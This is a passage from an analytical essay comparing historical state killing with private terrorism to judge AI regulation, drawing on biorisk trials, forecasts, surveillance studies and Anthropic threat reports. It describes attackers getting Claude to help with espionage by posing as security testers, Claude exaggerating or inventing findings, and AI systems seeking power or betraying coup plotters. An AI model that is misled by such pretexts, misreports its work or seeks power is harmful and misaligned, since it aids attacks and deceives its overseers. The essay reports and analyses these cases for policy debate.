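| Completed the core sequence of three tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first row shows the outcome that Hong and colleagues registered in advance, on which the two groups differ by one person. AI seemed to help most with growing cells. The difference on that task just missed statistical significance among all participants but reached it among those who attended regularly. The AI group also succeeded at it about six days sooner. Across the other tasks, people with AI tended to get further before failing, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

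Because completion rates were so low, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from making novices about a quarter less likely to succeed to more than doubling their chances. The researchers devised this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the registered outcome.

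The trial was also too small for the success rates it produced. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. At the observed rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They would probably have detected a large effect but could easily have missed a moderate one.

The weak result had to do partly with the models, which often made mistakes in the DNA assembly task, and partly with the people. Those who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Like Aum Shinrikyo's scientists, the participants lacked practical experience. Handling living cells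 is partly a manual skill, and watching someone do it may teach more than reading about it.

It is hard to know how far these results apply in late 2026. The newest models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out during its last few weeks and are now more than a year old. Better models tend to make fewer mistakes like the wrong answers about DNA, and Hong and colleagues mention specialised biology systems that already make fewer of them. They also warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst case. People have had another year to learn how to use AI, although better models will not necessarily improve anyone's manual skill.

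In other respects the trial was easier than a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and materials, and they did not have to hide from the police or combine the separate tasks into one project. The 5–7% who completed the core sequence were therefore still far from having a weapon. The trial also provides little evidence about trained people, because its participants were novices. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. If so, the relevant attacker may be a disaffected graduate student rather than a beginner.

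### From laboratory skill to expected deaths

Forecasters usually turn uplift into a death rate by multiplying the yearly chance of a catastrophe without AI. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year as a baseline, and at 1.5% if language models had reached several hypothetical levels of ability, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

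The experts' estimates imply very different death tolls depending on how bad the epidemic is.

| Deaths in the epidemic | Expected deaths a year at 0.3% | Expected deaths a year at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 300 | 1,500 |
| 1 million | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 million | 30,000 | 150,000 |

Terrorists killed about 4,800 people a year in 1970–1999. Even at the higher risk, an epidemic that barely passed the threshold would add fewer expected deaths a year than terrorists caused. An epidemic that killed 10 million people would add about thirty times the terrorist toll.

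The experts based the 0.3% on judgement rather than on an observed frequency, as an insurer's base rate would be, because no terrorist has killed even a hundred people with a biological weapon. "Human-caused" also covers epidemics caused by a government's weapon or a laboratory accident, so some of the risk in the table may come from states. The fivefold increase depends partly on models doing well on a written test, which Hong and colleagues found to be a poor guide to how much the models help a novice.

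*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* ties its forecast to practical ability instead. It combines historical cases with expert judgement and considers what would happen if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. If a study of the other parts of an attack also found a significant effect, the yearly chance that a lone terrorist would cause an epidemic might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The paper equates this increase with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an epidemic that kills roughly 2 million people. No attack of this kind has ever happened, but the expected deaths are twice the recorded yearly toll of terrorism in 1970–1999.

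Hong's trial is a rough check on whether AI had reached that level by mid-2025. The AI group did slightly worse on the core sequence, so there was no sign of a 10-point gain. But at the top of the trial's confidence interval, AI would raise a 6.6% success rate to about 17%, a gain of just over 10 points. The trial therefore makes such a large effect unlikely but doesn't quite rule it out. Its tasks were also simpler than making influenza.

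Forecasters had expected AI to help more in the trial than it did. In a companion survey, they predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that, after seeing the results, most of them slightly lowered their estimated chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They also thought an outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

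So the forecasters evidently saw laboratory skill as only one of several obstacles. An attacker also has to want mass death, obtain materials and avoid being caught. If every fivefold increase in skill doubles the risk, the 1.4-fold uplift from Hong's pooled model would raise it by only about 16%. The calculation is crude because the forecasters considered a single scenario, but it suggests that multiplying the rate at which terrorists kill by a measured uplift would exaggerate the effect. The baseline is a bigger problem, because if the true risk without AI is 0.03% a year instead of 0.3%, every expected death toll in the table above is ten times too high, and no laboratory trial could reveal the error.

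### Hacking and spying with commercial models

Lone attackers seem to have gained more from AI in hacking, which needs no laboratory. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a threat report by the AI company Anthropic, covers operations involving its Claude models that it had disrupted since the previous December. They fell into seven areas, including cyberattacks, surveillance, conventional weapons and biology. According to the news site CyberScoop, Anthropic concluded that AI had removed state-sponsored hackers' advantage in skill over lone criminals. One of its cases was a group of Chinese undergraduates producing tools for breaking into software. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) adds that the people behind these campaigns often supervised the AI rather than doing the hacking themselves.

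WDBO, a Florida radio station, carried a report that Anthropic had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons and had added stronger safeguards to its latest models. This shows that some people tried to get such help, but not that they could have made a weapon with it.

Anthropic has an interest in showing that its models are powerful and that its monitoring works. It can see only what people do with its own models, and it chose the most notable cases rather than typical ones. Still, its account of hacking fits with Hong's trial, because AI can carry out a network attack itself, whereas in a laboratory it can only advise a person who may lack the manual skill. AI's help with hacking has caused few deaths so far, because stealing data rarely kills anyone. The effect on deaths would be larger if attackers used AI to damage hospitals or power grids.

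Governments use the same models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software, against about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They got into a handful of the targets.

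Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. The hackers chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. To get Claude to cooperate, they claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences. They mostly used freely available hacking tools and wrote software that let Claude use them together. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the hackers had to check its results. For example, it claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

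Anthropic does not explain in the report how it traced the group to the Chinese state, and outsiders cannot easily check the 80–90% figure. If the attribution is right, a government that already had many skilled hackers still found it worthwhile to use a foreign company's commercial product. This supports Stephen Clare's point that a state can buy or copy a decisive technology instead of inventing it.

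AI may give a lone criminal skills he lacked, while mainly saving a state agency time and staff. The criminal probably gains more relative to where he started, but the agency started with far more, including protection from arrest and people to exploit stolen information.

The case also bears on whether developers should publish model weights. Anthropic could ban the accounts because the hackers were using Claude through its service, and it took about ten days to map the operation. If the group had downloaded a model of similar ability and run it on its own computers, no company could have noticed or stopped it, and the same is true of a private criminal.

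States have also used commercial models to watch their own people. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports, from the September threat report, that people linked to the governments of Mali, China and Iran used Claude in surveillance operations. In Mali, a single consultant for the national security authorities used it to build a system that collects mobile phone data. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) also lists cases connected with Russia and Yemen. A poor state used to need a team of engineers or a foreign supplier to build such a system. The Malian case suggests that one person may now be enough, although it doesn't show how well the system worked or what the authorities did with it.

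### Surveillance and arrests in China

Earlier research on China better shows what a government does with such systems. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) starts from the premise that people hide their opinions from a dictatorship that might punish them, so it cannot tell its determined opponents from the merely dissatisfied. It therefore spends money on public services to keep everyone reasonably content. If surveillance reveals the determined opponents, the government can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

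Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police programme that began with population databases, identity tracking and internet monitoring, and later added street cameras. Because some places completed their systems earlier than others, Xu could compare changes in spending and arrests in counties that had a system with changes over the same years in counties that did not.

Counties with completed databases and tracking systems spent between 3.6% and 11.6% more on public security, depending on the statistical method. The average county arrested 0.13 political activists a year. Counties that piloted the cameras arrested about 0.1 more, which almost doubled the number of political prisoners. Welfare spending grew more slowly in counties with surveillance, as the theory predicts. The finding on political prisoners still held when Xu excluded Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing, where repression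 is heaviest.

The absolute increase is small, at 0.1 extra arrests a year in each of roughly 660 pilot counties, or about 65 in total. The figures come from a database of known political prisoners, which must miss many people, but even ten times as many arrests would be very different from mass killing. By 2017 the gap between the two groups of counties had closed. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most of the dissidents, or that the rest had learned to hide.

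*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied facial recognition, which brings the evidence closer to modern AI. It matched reports of local unrest with government purchases. According to ScienceBlog, the data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts. Police forces bought more facial recognition technology and more high-resolution cameras in the three months after an episode.

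It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because the places that buy the most also have the most unrest. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which affects how likely protests are but which the police can't control. When the weather made protests more likely, unrest rose less in places where the police had already bought a lot of facial recognition. AI bought by other government departments made no such difference, which is good evidence that the police systems were responsible. But the data on unrest come from public reports, so if places that invest in surveillance also get better at keeping protests out of the news, the systems would appear to reduce unrest more than they really did.

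Beraja and colleagues also found that police forces that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer officers, and that a larger share of those they hired had skilled desk jobs. A ruler who needs fewer people to keep order has fewer people who might refuse to do it. The companies that won contracts after unrest also became about three times as likely to start exporting, so one government's demand for control can make the technology available to others. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

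### Internet access and killing in Syria

Unlike Xu and Beraja, who studied a stable country, Anita Gohdes studied one at war. In *Repression Technology* (Gohdes, 2020), she argues that a government at war has to choose between leaving the internet on and shutting it down. Leaving it on lets the government read people's messages and find particular opponents. Shutting it down makes it harder for opponents to organise, but the government loses that information and kills less selectively.

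Gohdes combined records of killings by the Syrian government with data on internet access in each province. In an early version of the analysis, Gohdes (2014) found that about one killing in four targeted a particular person where the internet was fully available, compared with fewer than one in ten where there was none. Her summary of the finished research in the CPH Tech Policy Brief, which covers 2011 to 2015, describes the same pattern. Online surveillance mattered less where the government already had forces on the ground and could collect information by traditional means.

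Military offensives, rather than internet access, may explain the difference. The government chose when and where to cut access, and Gohdes found that it timed large shutdowns to coincide with offensives. An army that shells a town kills indiscriminately whether or not the residents are online. Surveillance could also raise the share of killings that are targeted while either raising or lowering the total. Suppose a government wants to kill 1,000 opposition organisers. If one killing in ten hits an organiser, it will kill 10,000 people, and if one in four does, it will kill 4,000. But if better surveillance also let it identify 3,000 organisers, it would kill 12,000 people at the same one-in-four rate.

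Shutdowns also affect the death counts. Gohdes argues that Iran cut off the internet for about a week during the protests of November 2019 partly to cover up killings by the security forces. Uppsala's count depends on someone reporting a death. A government that controls the network can therefore reduce its recorded toll without killing fewer people, which an armed group without that control usually cannot do.

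### Whether surveillance replaces killing

Some evidence suggests that governments kill less when they have better surveillance. Xu cites a comparison of communist Bulgaria with Iraq, in which Bulgaria's security service gave up mass repression once it had detailed information on individuals. Xu's later research, in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), suggests that digital surveillance discourages people from taking part in politics and meets little resistance because it hardly intrudes on their lives. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, also find that people in China who know they are being watched tend to follow the rules without being forced. But the effect wears off as people get used to surveillance and reconsider how likely they are to be punished. A government may then have to bring back some of the force that surveillance had replaced.

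The studies of China can't show that surveillance replaces mass killing, because the Chinese government was not killing on Mao's scale in the years they cover. Xu also limits his theory to stable dictatorships and accepts that a regime close to collapse might still turn to indiscriminate violence. Nearly all the mass killings on Barbara Harff's list began during or just after a war or an upheaval. Of the countries studied here, Syria comes closest to those conditions, and its government used surveillance and mass killing together. Dictatorships in general seem to add digital methods while keeping their old ones.

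Surveillance might therefore reduce killing in quiet times and make it more efficient in a war. If surveillance replaced half of the killing by governments, the ratio of government killings to terrorist killings would fall from 60:1 to 30:1, even if many more people lived in fear. The historical rate would then overstate future deaths, but deaths are a poor measure of the harm in this case, as Bryan Caplan noticed. If surveillance instead helped governments find and kill twice as many people, the ratio would double to 120:1, and the historical rate would understate both the deaths and the harm.

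The risk of mass killing also depends on how long a regime lasts. If a dictatorship has a 1% chance each year of beginning a mass killing and survives for 30 years, the chance that it does so at some point is 26%. If surveillance halves the yearly risk but keeps the regime in power for 60 years, the chance is still 26%. Dictatorships that rely heavily on digital repression do tend to last longer, although the repression may not be the reason. A study that follows a country for ten years would show the lower yearly risk but not the effect of the regime's longer survival.

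Better information could also affect deaths from famine, which make up a large part of the deaths attributed to states. China's procurement system could not adjust to bad harvests in 1959–61. A government with accurate data on every county might have noticed the shortages in time to leave more grain in the countryside, or it might have used the same data to find grain that peasants had hidden. If Mao knew early that people were starving and kept to his policy anyway, better data would have saved very few of them.

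## Whether the historical rates carry over to AI

The historical death rates are a fair forecast only if AI doesn't change the conditions that kept private attackers weak and made some governments murderous. Critics of the death-toll argument have several reasons to think it will. Some of these reasons support closer control of private users, while others suggest that states are more dangerous than the death tolls indicate.

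### What small groups could do and what they wanted

In *The Case for Tyranny* (2020), the philosopher Michael Huemer presents the first very strong argument he had found against libertarianism. It starts from the same record as the death-toll argument. Terrorists have killed hundreds of people at a time, and once thousands, and until now only governments could kill more. Huemer attributes this difference to the limited capabilities of private killers, which technology can change.

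Huemer expects technology to keep getting more powerful, cheaper to use and open to abuse. A jet, for example, carries enough fuel to take hundreds of people across an ocean, and the September 11 hijackers used that fuel as a weapon. If the trend goes on long enough, he argues, a single person will be able to destroy everything cheaply, and among 8 billion people at least one will want to. He doubts that governments can restrict every such technology in time. He also thinks defences usually lose because destruction is cheaper. When the Soviets considered building a missile defence, the American defence secretary told them the United States would respond by building more missiles.

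Huemer is left with constant surveillance of everyone, including officials, and ends by asking readers for a better idea. One reader objected that the state has historically been the best tool for ruining whole peoples. Huemer agreed, but replied that this doesn't show how to stop a crazy individual.

He gives no dates, so his argument might describe the world in 2035 or in 2500. He also chose an example that favours his argument, missile defence. Defence doesn't always lose, since vaccines have defeated some diseases at low cost.

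In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) imagines a world in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could not keep the method secret for long or confiscate all the glass, and people would soon start destroying cities. Bostrom regards it as luck that a real nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

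Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no one can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He calls people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual", and finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which would be over 8,000 people today.

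Bostrom weighs how easy a weapon is to make against how much it can destroy. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but civilisation would probably not last more than a few years if a year's work by the same team could produce a disease that kills billions. Studies of uplift measure only how easy a task becomes, but a small uplift could matter more than a large one if it puts a far worse weapon within reach.

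Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique of his paper, points out that he says mass surveillance would be necessary if a single attack could kill billions, not that it is necessary now.

The usual reply is that hardly anyone has wanted to kill without limit. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) describes the groups that did as a small and distinct subset of terrorists whose ambition far exceeded their ability. Some, like Aum Shinrikyo, wanted to destroy a world they saw as corrupt to make way for a better one. Others were environmental extremists who wanted to rid the planet of people. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider it extremely unlikely that terrorists will destroy humanity in the near or medium term.

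The danger is smaller than the number of people who want everyone dead would suggest. Among 8 billion people, at least a handful almost certainly do, but an attack on that scale is much harder for one person than for a group. The members of a group would have to share the motive, and few ideologies could persuade several people that the world should end.

AI might remove this protection by doing the work of the colleagues a lone attacker lacks. The attacker would then not have to persuade anyone, and the historical frequency of groups like Aum would be a poor guide to how often people would attempt an attack. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks unskilled and disturbed individuals might gain the most from AI, though he accepts that many terrorists are relatively well educated. In the same passage, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes, he worries that advances in biology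 could allow attacks on people of a particular ancestry. This weakens the reply, since many more people in history have wanted to destroy one ethnic group than to destroy everyone.

The number of willing attackers may also grow. *Beyond Misuse*, an article on AI and terrorism, argues that AI is disrupting labour markets and institutions in ways that have historically led to political violence.

Even if the number of such groups stays the same, a few may be enough. Aum and al-Qaeda are two in fifty years, which gives a 4% chance of a new one each year. If AI gave each group a 10% chance of succeeding with a pathogen, the yearly chance of a successful attack would be 0.4%. If the attack killed 100,000 people, the expected toll would be 400 deaths a year, less than a tenth of the average yearly toll from terrorism in 1970–1999. If it killed 100 million, the expected toll would be 400,000 a year,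 more than governments killed in an average year of the same period.

Bostrom thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual by discouraging would-be attackers would reduce this kind of risk by only about 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Halving the supply of attackers prevents the disaster only if the number needed falls between the new supply and the old one, a gap of 0.3 of a power of ten. If the number needed could lie anywhere across five powers of ten, with each power equally likely, that gap is 6% of the range.

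The low toll of past terrorism is poor evidence of how much harm private attackers could do with better weapons. Whether AI will give them such weapons is a separate question, and a 2025 laboratory trial with novices found no clear sign that it will.

### Whether safety rules belong with Stalin's

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has argued for spreading advanced AI widely, saying that a balance of power makes people safe. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, David Wroe of the Australian think tank ASPI accuses him and others of misrepresenting the alternative as a sinister concentration of power in a government and one or two companies. Wroe says the real alternative is regulation by elected, accountable governments. He also doubts that 8.3 billion people with powerful AI would settle into a stable balance, given how hard it was to work out a stable nuclear strategy for two superpowers.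 He notes that even Zuckerberg made an exception for biological threats.

Wroe is right that Stalin's government is a poor reference class for an elected one, because elected governments have seldom murdered their own citizens in large numbers. An AI licensing office is also more like the agencies that license aircraft or medicines, which do not carry out mass killings, than like the Soviet secret police.

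But a power can outlast the government that created it. Suppose a democracy has a 0.5% chance each year of becoming a dictatorship. Over fifty years, the chance that a dictator inherits the powers its parliament created is 22%. Howard warns that the effects of licensing may be impossible to undo, and that a licensing board could become the most powerful group in the world.

Democracies sometimes abuse such powers too. *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog post by an AI safety researcher, gives two American examples, the hunt for communists in the McCarthy era and the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed. Both responded to real threats, Soviet spies and terrorists, but the post concludes that the loss of freedom wasn't worth it. Neither led to mass killing, so these examples support a worry about liberty much better than one about deaths.

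How much a dictator would gain depends on which powers he inherits. In the comments on Tabarrok's blog post *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo proposes that, at a minimum, companies should have to tell the public what their internal systems can do. A dictator could do little with that requirement. He would gain much more from the power to check how people use the chips in their own computers, which Howard argues effective limits on training would eventually require.

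Bostrom describes the extreme case of surveillance, in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers review anything suspicious. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He suggests a system that works only with permission from several independent bodies, which would help as long as they stayed independent. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times could lower the risk of totalitarianism by removing the need for a worse one built in a panic. That is possible, but only if a government in a panic would leave the careful system's safeguards alone.

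AI could also weaken the restraints that make democracies safer. Rulers have always needed soldiers, clerks and guards, who can refuse orders. During the Cuban missile crisis, the captain and the political officer of a Soviet submarine agreed to launch a nuclear torpedo. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), their agreement would have been enough on any other submarine in the area. But the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard and talked the captain out of it. In August 1991, the leaders of the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. The coup still failed within days, partly because soldiers refused to attack the crowds around the Russian parliament.

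A ruler with obedient AI systems would need far fewer people to go along with mass killing. This would matter more in a democracy or an unstable dictatorship, where refusal can still stop a leader, than in a regime like Stalin's, where enough people obeyed anyway. The low rate at which democracies have killed their own citizens is therefore a less reliable guide if AI takes over the work of officials and soldiers.

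### Killing that states prevent

The death-toll argument counts the people governments killed but not those they saved. Police and courts deter murder, and a working state stops feuds from turning into small wars. A fair account would subtract the deaths states prevent from the deaths they cause.

Homicide rates give some idea of the size of this effect. Around 450,000 people die by homicide worldwide each year, or about 6 in every 100,000. Japan's rate is below 1 per 100,000, while countries where gangs control whole districts have had rates above 40. Historians' estimates for late medieval England, where the state was weak, are often more than ten times England's present rate. Wealth, medicine and changing customs must explain part of the decline, so it isn't all due to the state.

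If the homicide rate without states would have been 60 per 100,000 throughout the twentieth century, ten times its present level, then states prevented 54 deaths per 100,000 people each year. With an average world population of about 3 billion, that is about 1.6 million deaths a year, slightly more than the 1.4 million people a year that states murdered by the corrected total from Rummel's data. If the rate without states would have been only three times the present level, states prevented about 360,000 deaths a year, about a quarter of the number they murdered.

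Evidence from societies without states would make the balance look much better for states. According to an estimate quoted on Econlib, war would have killed 2 billion people in the twentieth century, or 20 million a year, if death rates had matched those of stateless societies. That estimate may be too high, because archaeologists are more likely to notice and study sites with signs of violence, and anthropologists often observed stateless peoples after settlers had taken land or brought guns. The ability to tax and conscript also makes states' wars deadlier, and Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on it.

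The net effect of having a state is the wrong quantity for AI policy, because nobody in this debate proposes to abolish the police. Nearly every state prevents murders, but a few regimes carried out most of the state killing, using powers that ordinary policing does not need. Denmark, for example, keeps its homicide rate low without labour camps. A rule on AI should therefore be judged by both the attacks it would prevent and the abuse it would make possible.

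Counting all homicides also changes the comparison between states and private killers. The estimate of private killings rises from 10,000 to about 450,000 a year, and the ratio of state to private killing falls from 140:1 to about 3:1. By Uppsala's count, governments have killed about 27,000 civilians a year since 1989, so ordinary murderers have killed many times more people than governments in that period.

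Most of these murders have little to do with AI misuse, because someone who wants to kill a spouse or a rival already has the means and usually wants no other victims. The homicide figures still help in judging motives. Hundreds of thousands of people a year are willing to kill someone, but only a tiny number have tried to kill thousands.

### Harms that deaths leave out

Caplan pointed out that a dictatorship with a docile population can do enormous harm without killing many people. Bostrom adds that under constant observation, people with unpopular beliefs could no longer protect themselves by staying anonymous, and others might become guarded and conventional.

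One way to compare oppression with deaths is to measure both in years of life. Suppose a regime rules a billion people, each year under it is worth 10% less than a year in freedom, and each death loses 40 years of life. The regime then does harm equivalent to losing 100 million years of life annually, or 2.5 million deaths. Even if the regime kills nobody, that exceeds the 1.4 million people a year whom governments killed in the twentieth century. With a loss of 1% instead of 10%, the figure is 250,000 deaths. Neither percentage rests on any evidence, but leaving oppression out of the comparison sets the loss at zero, which is too low if oppression is bad at all.

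Private attackers also do harm that death tolls don't measure. Aum's attack on the Tokyo subway injured thousands of people. The lockdowns against COVID-19 caused a global recession, and an engineered epidemic could cause another. Insurgents who hold territory oppress the people living there, as Islamic State did. These harms are probably smaller than those of a totalitarian state that lasts for decades, because private attackers rarely govern anyone for long.

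The two kinds of harm can also be linked, because a large enough attack could produce the kind of government that opponents of regulation fear. In Bostrom's scenario where nuclear weapons are easy to make, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter after terrorists had destroyed a few major cities. Preventing such an attack would protect liberty as well as lives, provided that the preventive measures take away less freedom than the response to an attack would.

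### Outcomes with no past frequency

Humanity has never gone extinct, and no dictatorship has been permanent. Hendrycks and colleagues count extinction and permanent dictatorship as existential catastrophes, meaning disasters from which humanity could not recover. The base rate for either would be zero, but we can infer very little about the danger from that. If an event has not happened in a hundred years, its yearly chance could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. The record is even less informative about extinction, because nobody would survive to record one.

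These outcomes could still dominate the comparison. Huemer supposes that humanity might last another million years, with 8 billion people alive at a time and lives of 80 years:

future lives = 8 billion × 1,000,000 ÷ 80 = 100 trillion

A one-in-a-million chance of extinction then means an expected loss of 100 million lives. By the corrected total, governments killed 140 million people in the twentieth century. The result depends heavily on the first assumption. If humanity would otherwise last 10,000 years, the expected loss is 1 million lives. Many people also reject the idea that preventing a future birth is as bad as killing someone, and on their view Huemer's figure greatly overstates the loss.

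Bostrom suggests, as a rough assumption, that if a future technology let an average person kill at least a million people, the true figure might be about equally likely to be 1 million, 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion or everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the average of those five is about 1.8 billion, and nearly 90% of it comes from the last case. The expected harm from such a weapon therefore depends mostly on the chance that it could kill everyone.

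States also pose a risk of permanent dictatorship, which Stephen Clare put at about 0.3% over roughly the next century. If permanent dictatorship would be as bad as extinction, private attackers would be the greater danger only if their chance of causing extinction in the same period were above 0.3%. Kallenborn and Ackerman call that chance extremely low but give no number.

People also disagree about whether extinction is worse than permanent totalitarian stagnation. One commenter on Tabarrok's post preferred extinction, and believed that people who push for totalitarianism have never lived under it. Another replied that people who push for extinction haven't experienced it either.

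Historical records can still help estimate how often someone will try, because they show how often groups seek mass death and how dictatorships end. They can't establish how likely an attempt with a new technology is to succeed. Clare's figure of 5% for that chance was a guess, and changing it to 1% or 20% would change the result more than any correction to Rummel's data.

### Firms and AI systems

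The companies that train the most capable models are neither governments nor terrorists. Howard expects companies with full access to their own models to pull steadily ahead of everyone else, because better AI helps build better AI. If one company's secret model handled most of what people read and write, the company could shape what they believed and censor whatever it liked.

History has few examples of private organisations with that much power. The Congo Free State is one, but a single case isn't enough to estimate a rate. Its companies also had their own armed men, whereas AI companies have no armies and are subject to the laws of states that do. A government could take over an AI company or work closely with it, and the danger would then resemble state abuse more than private misuse.

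AI systems might also act against everyone's wishes, including those of the companies that built them. Amodei has described advanced AI as "a country of geniuses in a data center", and *All Watched Over* asks whether the company or the AI would rule such a country. Hendrycks and colleagues treat rogue AI and malicious use as separate sources of risk. A system might pursue a badly specified goal to extremes, its goals might change over time, or it might seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. Death tolls from terrorism and tyranny reflect human motives and institutions, so they are no guide to how often AI systems would act against everyone's wishes.

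People who abuse AI could make an AI takeover more likely. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who used AI to seize a country would have to trust it with so much that a disloyal system could easily take power for itself. The plotters would also struggle to use other people to keep the AI in check. If so, some of the risk from rogue AI should be counted as part of the risk from would-be dictators.

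Wide access also carries a version of this risk. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that when many people hold a dangerous technology, the least cautious may decide what happens. Suppose each organisation with a dangerous model has a 1% chance of releasing it or losing control of it. The chance that at least one does so is about 5% with 5 organisations and 63% with 100. But if only one organisation has such a system and it fails, nobody else may have an AI strong enough to stop it. For rogue AI, whether few or many holders would be safer therefore depends on whether a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe or other systems could contain it.

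### How much AI would have to change the rates

If the historical rates were the right starting point, AI could still push private killing above state killing by increasing it by a much larger factor. Governments killed between 1.4 and 2.6 million people a year in the twentieth century. The lower figure uses the corrected total, and the upper one uses Rummel's own final total. Terrorists killed roughly 10,000 people a year from 1970 to 2019. For the two to become equal, private killing would have to grow by a factor 140 to 260 times as large as the factor for state killing. If AI doubled state killing, for example, private killing would have to grow by a factor of 280 to 520.

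Private killing could match state killing through a single enormous attack, though almost certainly not through more attacks of the usual size. A 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 100 million people adds 1 million expected deaths a year, a hundred times the recorded annual toll of terrorism. The last column of the table shows how often such an attack would have to happen for private killing to equal state killing, assuming that AI leaves state killing unchanged.

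| Basis for the rates | State deaths a year | Non-state deaths a year | Ratio | 100-million-death attack needed once every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rummel's final total, 1900–1999 | 2.6 million | 10,000 | 260 to 1 | 39 years |
| Corrected total, 1900–1999 | 1.4 million | 10,000 | 140 to 1 | 72 years |
| Rummel's data and the GTD, 1970–1999 | 280,000 | 4,800 | 60 to 1 | 360 years |
| Uppsala data, 1989–2025 | 27,000 | 8,400 | 3 to 1 | 5,400 years |
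| Uppsala data without Rwanda | 5,100 | 8,400 | 0.6 to 1 | none needed |

With the century's rates, the death-toll argument holds unless the risk of catastrophic misuse is very high. With post-1989 rates, a risk of about 0.02% a year is enough to overturn it, and without Rwanda, those rates don't support the argument even if there is no such risk.

For comparison, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% with much more capable models. If one in ten such epidemics killed 100 million people and private attackers caused all of them, the chance of a 100-million-death attack would be between 0.03% and 0.15% a year. Either figure would reverse the order in the Uppsala data, but neither would do so in the first three rows. The one-in-ten share is only an assumption, and part of the risk the experts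 estimated comes from states and laboratory accidents.

The post-1989 rows are also biased against the death-toll argument. They include a catastrophe on the non-state side that has never happened, but the state side includes only what governments did in 37 years without a new Stalin or Mao. The three deadliest regimes of the twentieth century killed about 28 million people each, or 840,000 a year averaged over the century. If the risk of another such regime is now a quarter of what it was, that adds 210,000 expected deaths a year to the state side, and a 100-million-death attack would have to happen about once every 440 years to make the two sides equal.

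### What a rule on AI would change

A policy should be judged by how much it changes each danger, which can't be worked out from the ratio of government killings to terrorist killings. Even if governments always killed a hundred times as many people as terrorists, a rule that prevented some terrorist attacks and had no effect on governments would save lives. A rule that prevented few attacks but made a murderous regime slightly more likely could increase deaths overall, even if terrorists killed more people than governments.

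The comparison needs two numbers, the expected deaths that the rule prevents each year and the yearly deaths under the regime that it might help to create. The rule breaks even when

increase in the probability of the regime = deaths prevented a year ÷ deaths a year under the regime

Suppose there is a 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 100 million people, and a rule halves that chance. The rule prevents 500,000 expected deaths a year. If an abusive regime would kill 2 million people a year, the rule breaks even when it raises the chance that the regime is in power in any given year by 25 percentage points. The table gives the break-even increase for other cases.

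| Expected deaths the rule prevents each year | Regime kills 2 million a year | Regime kills 200,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
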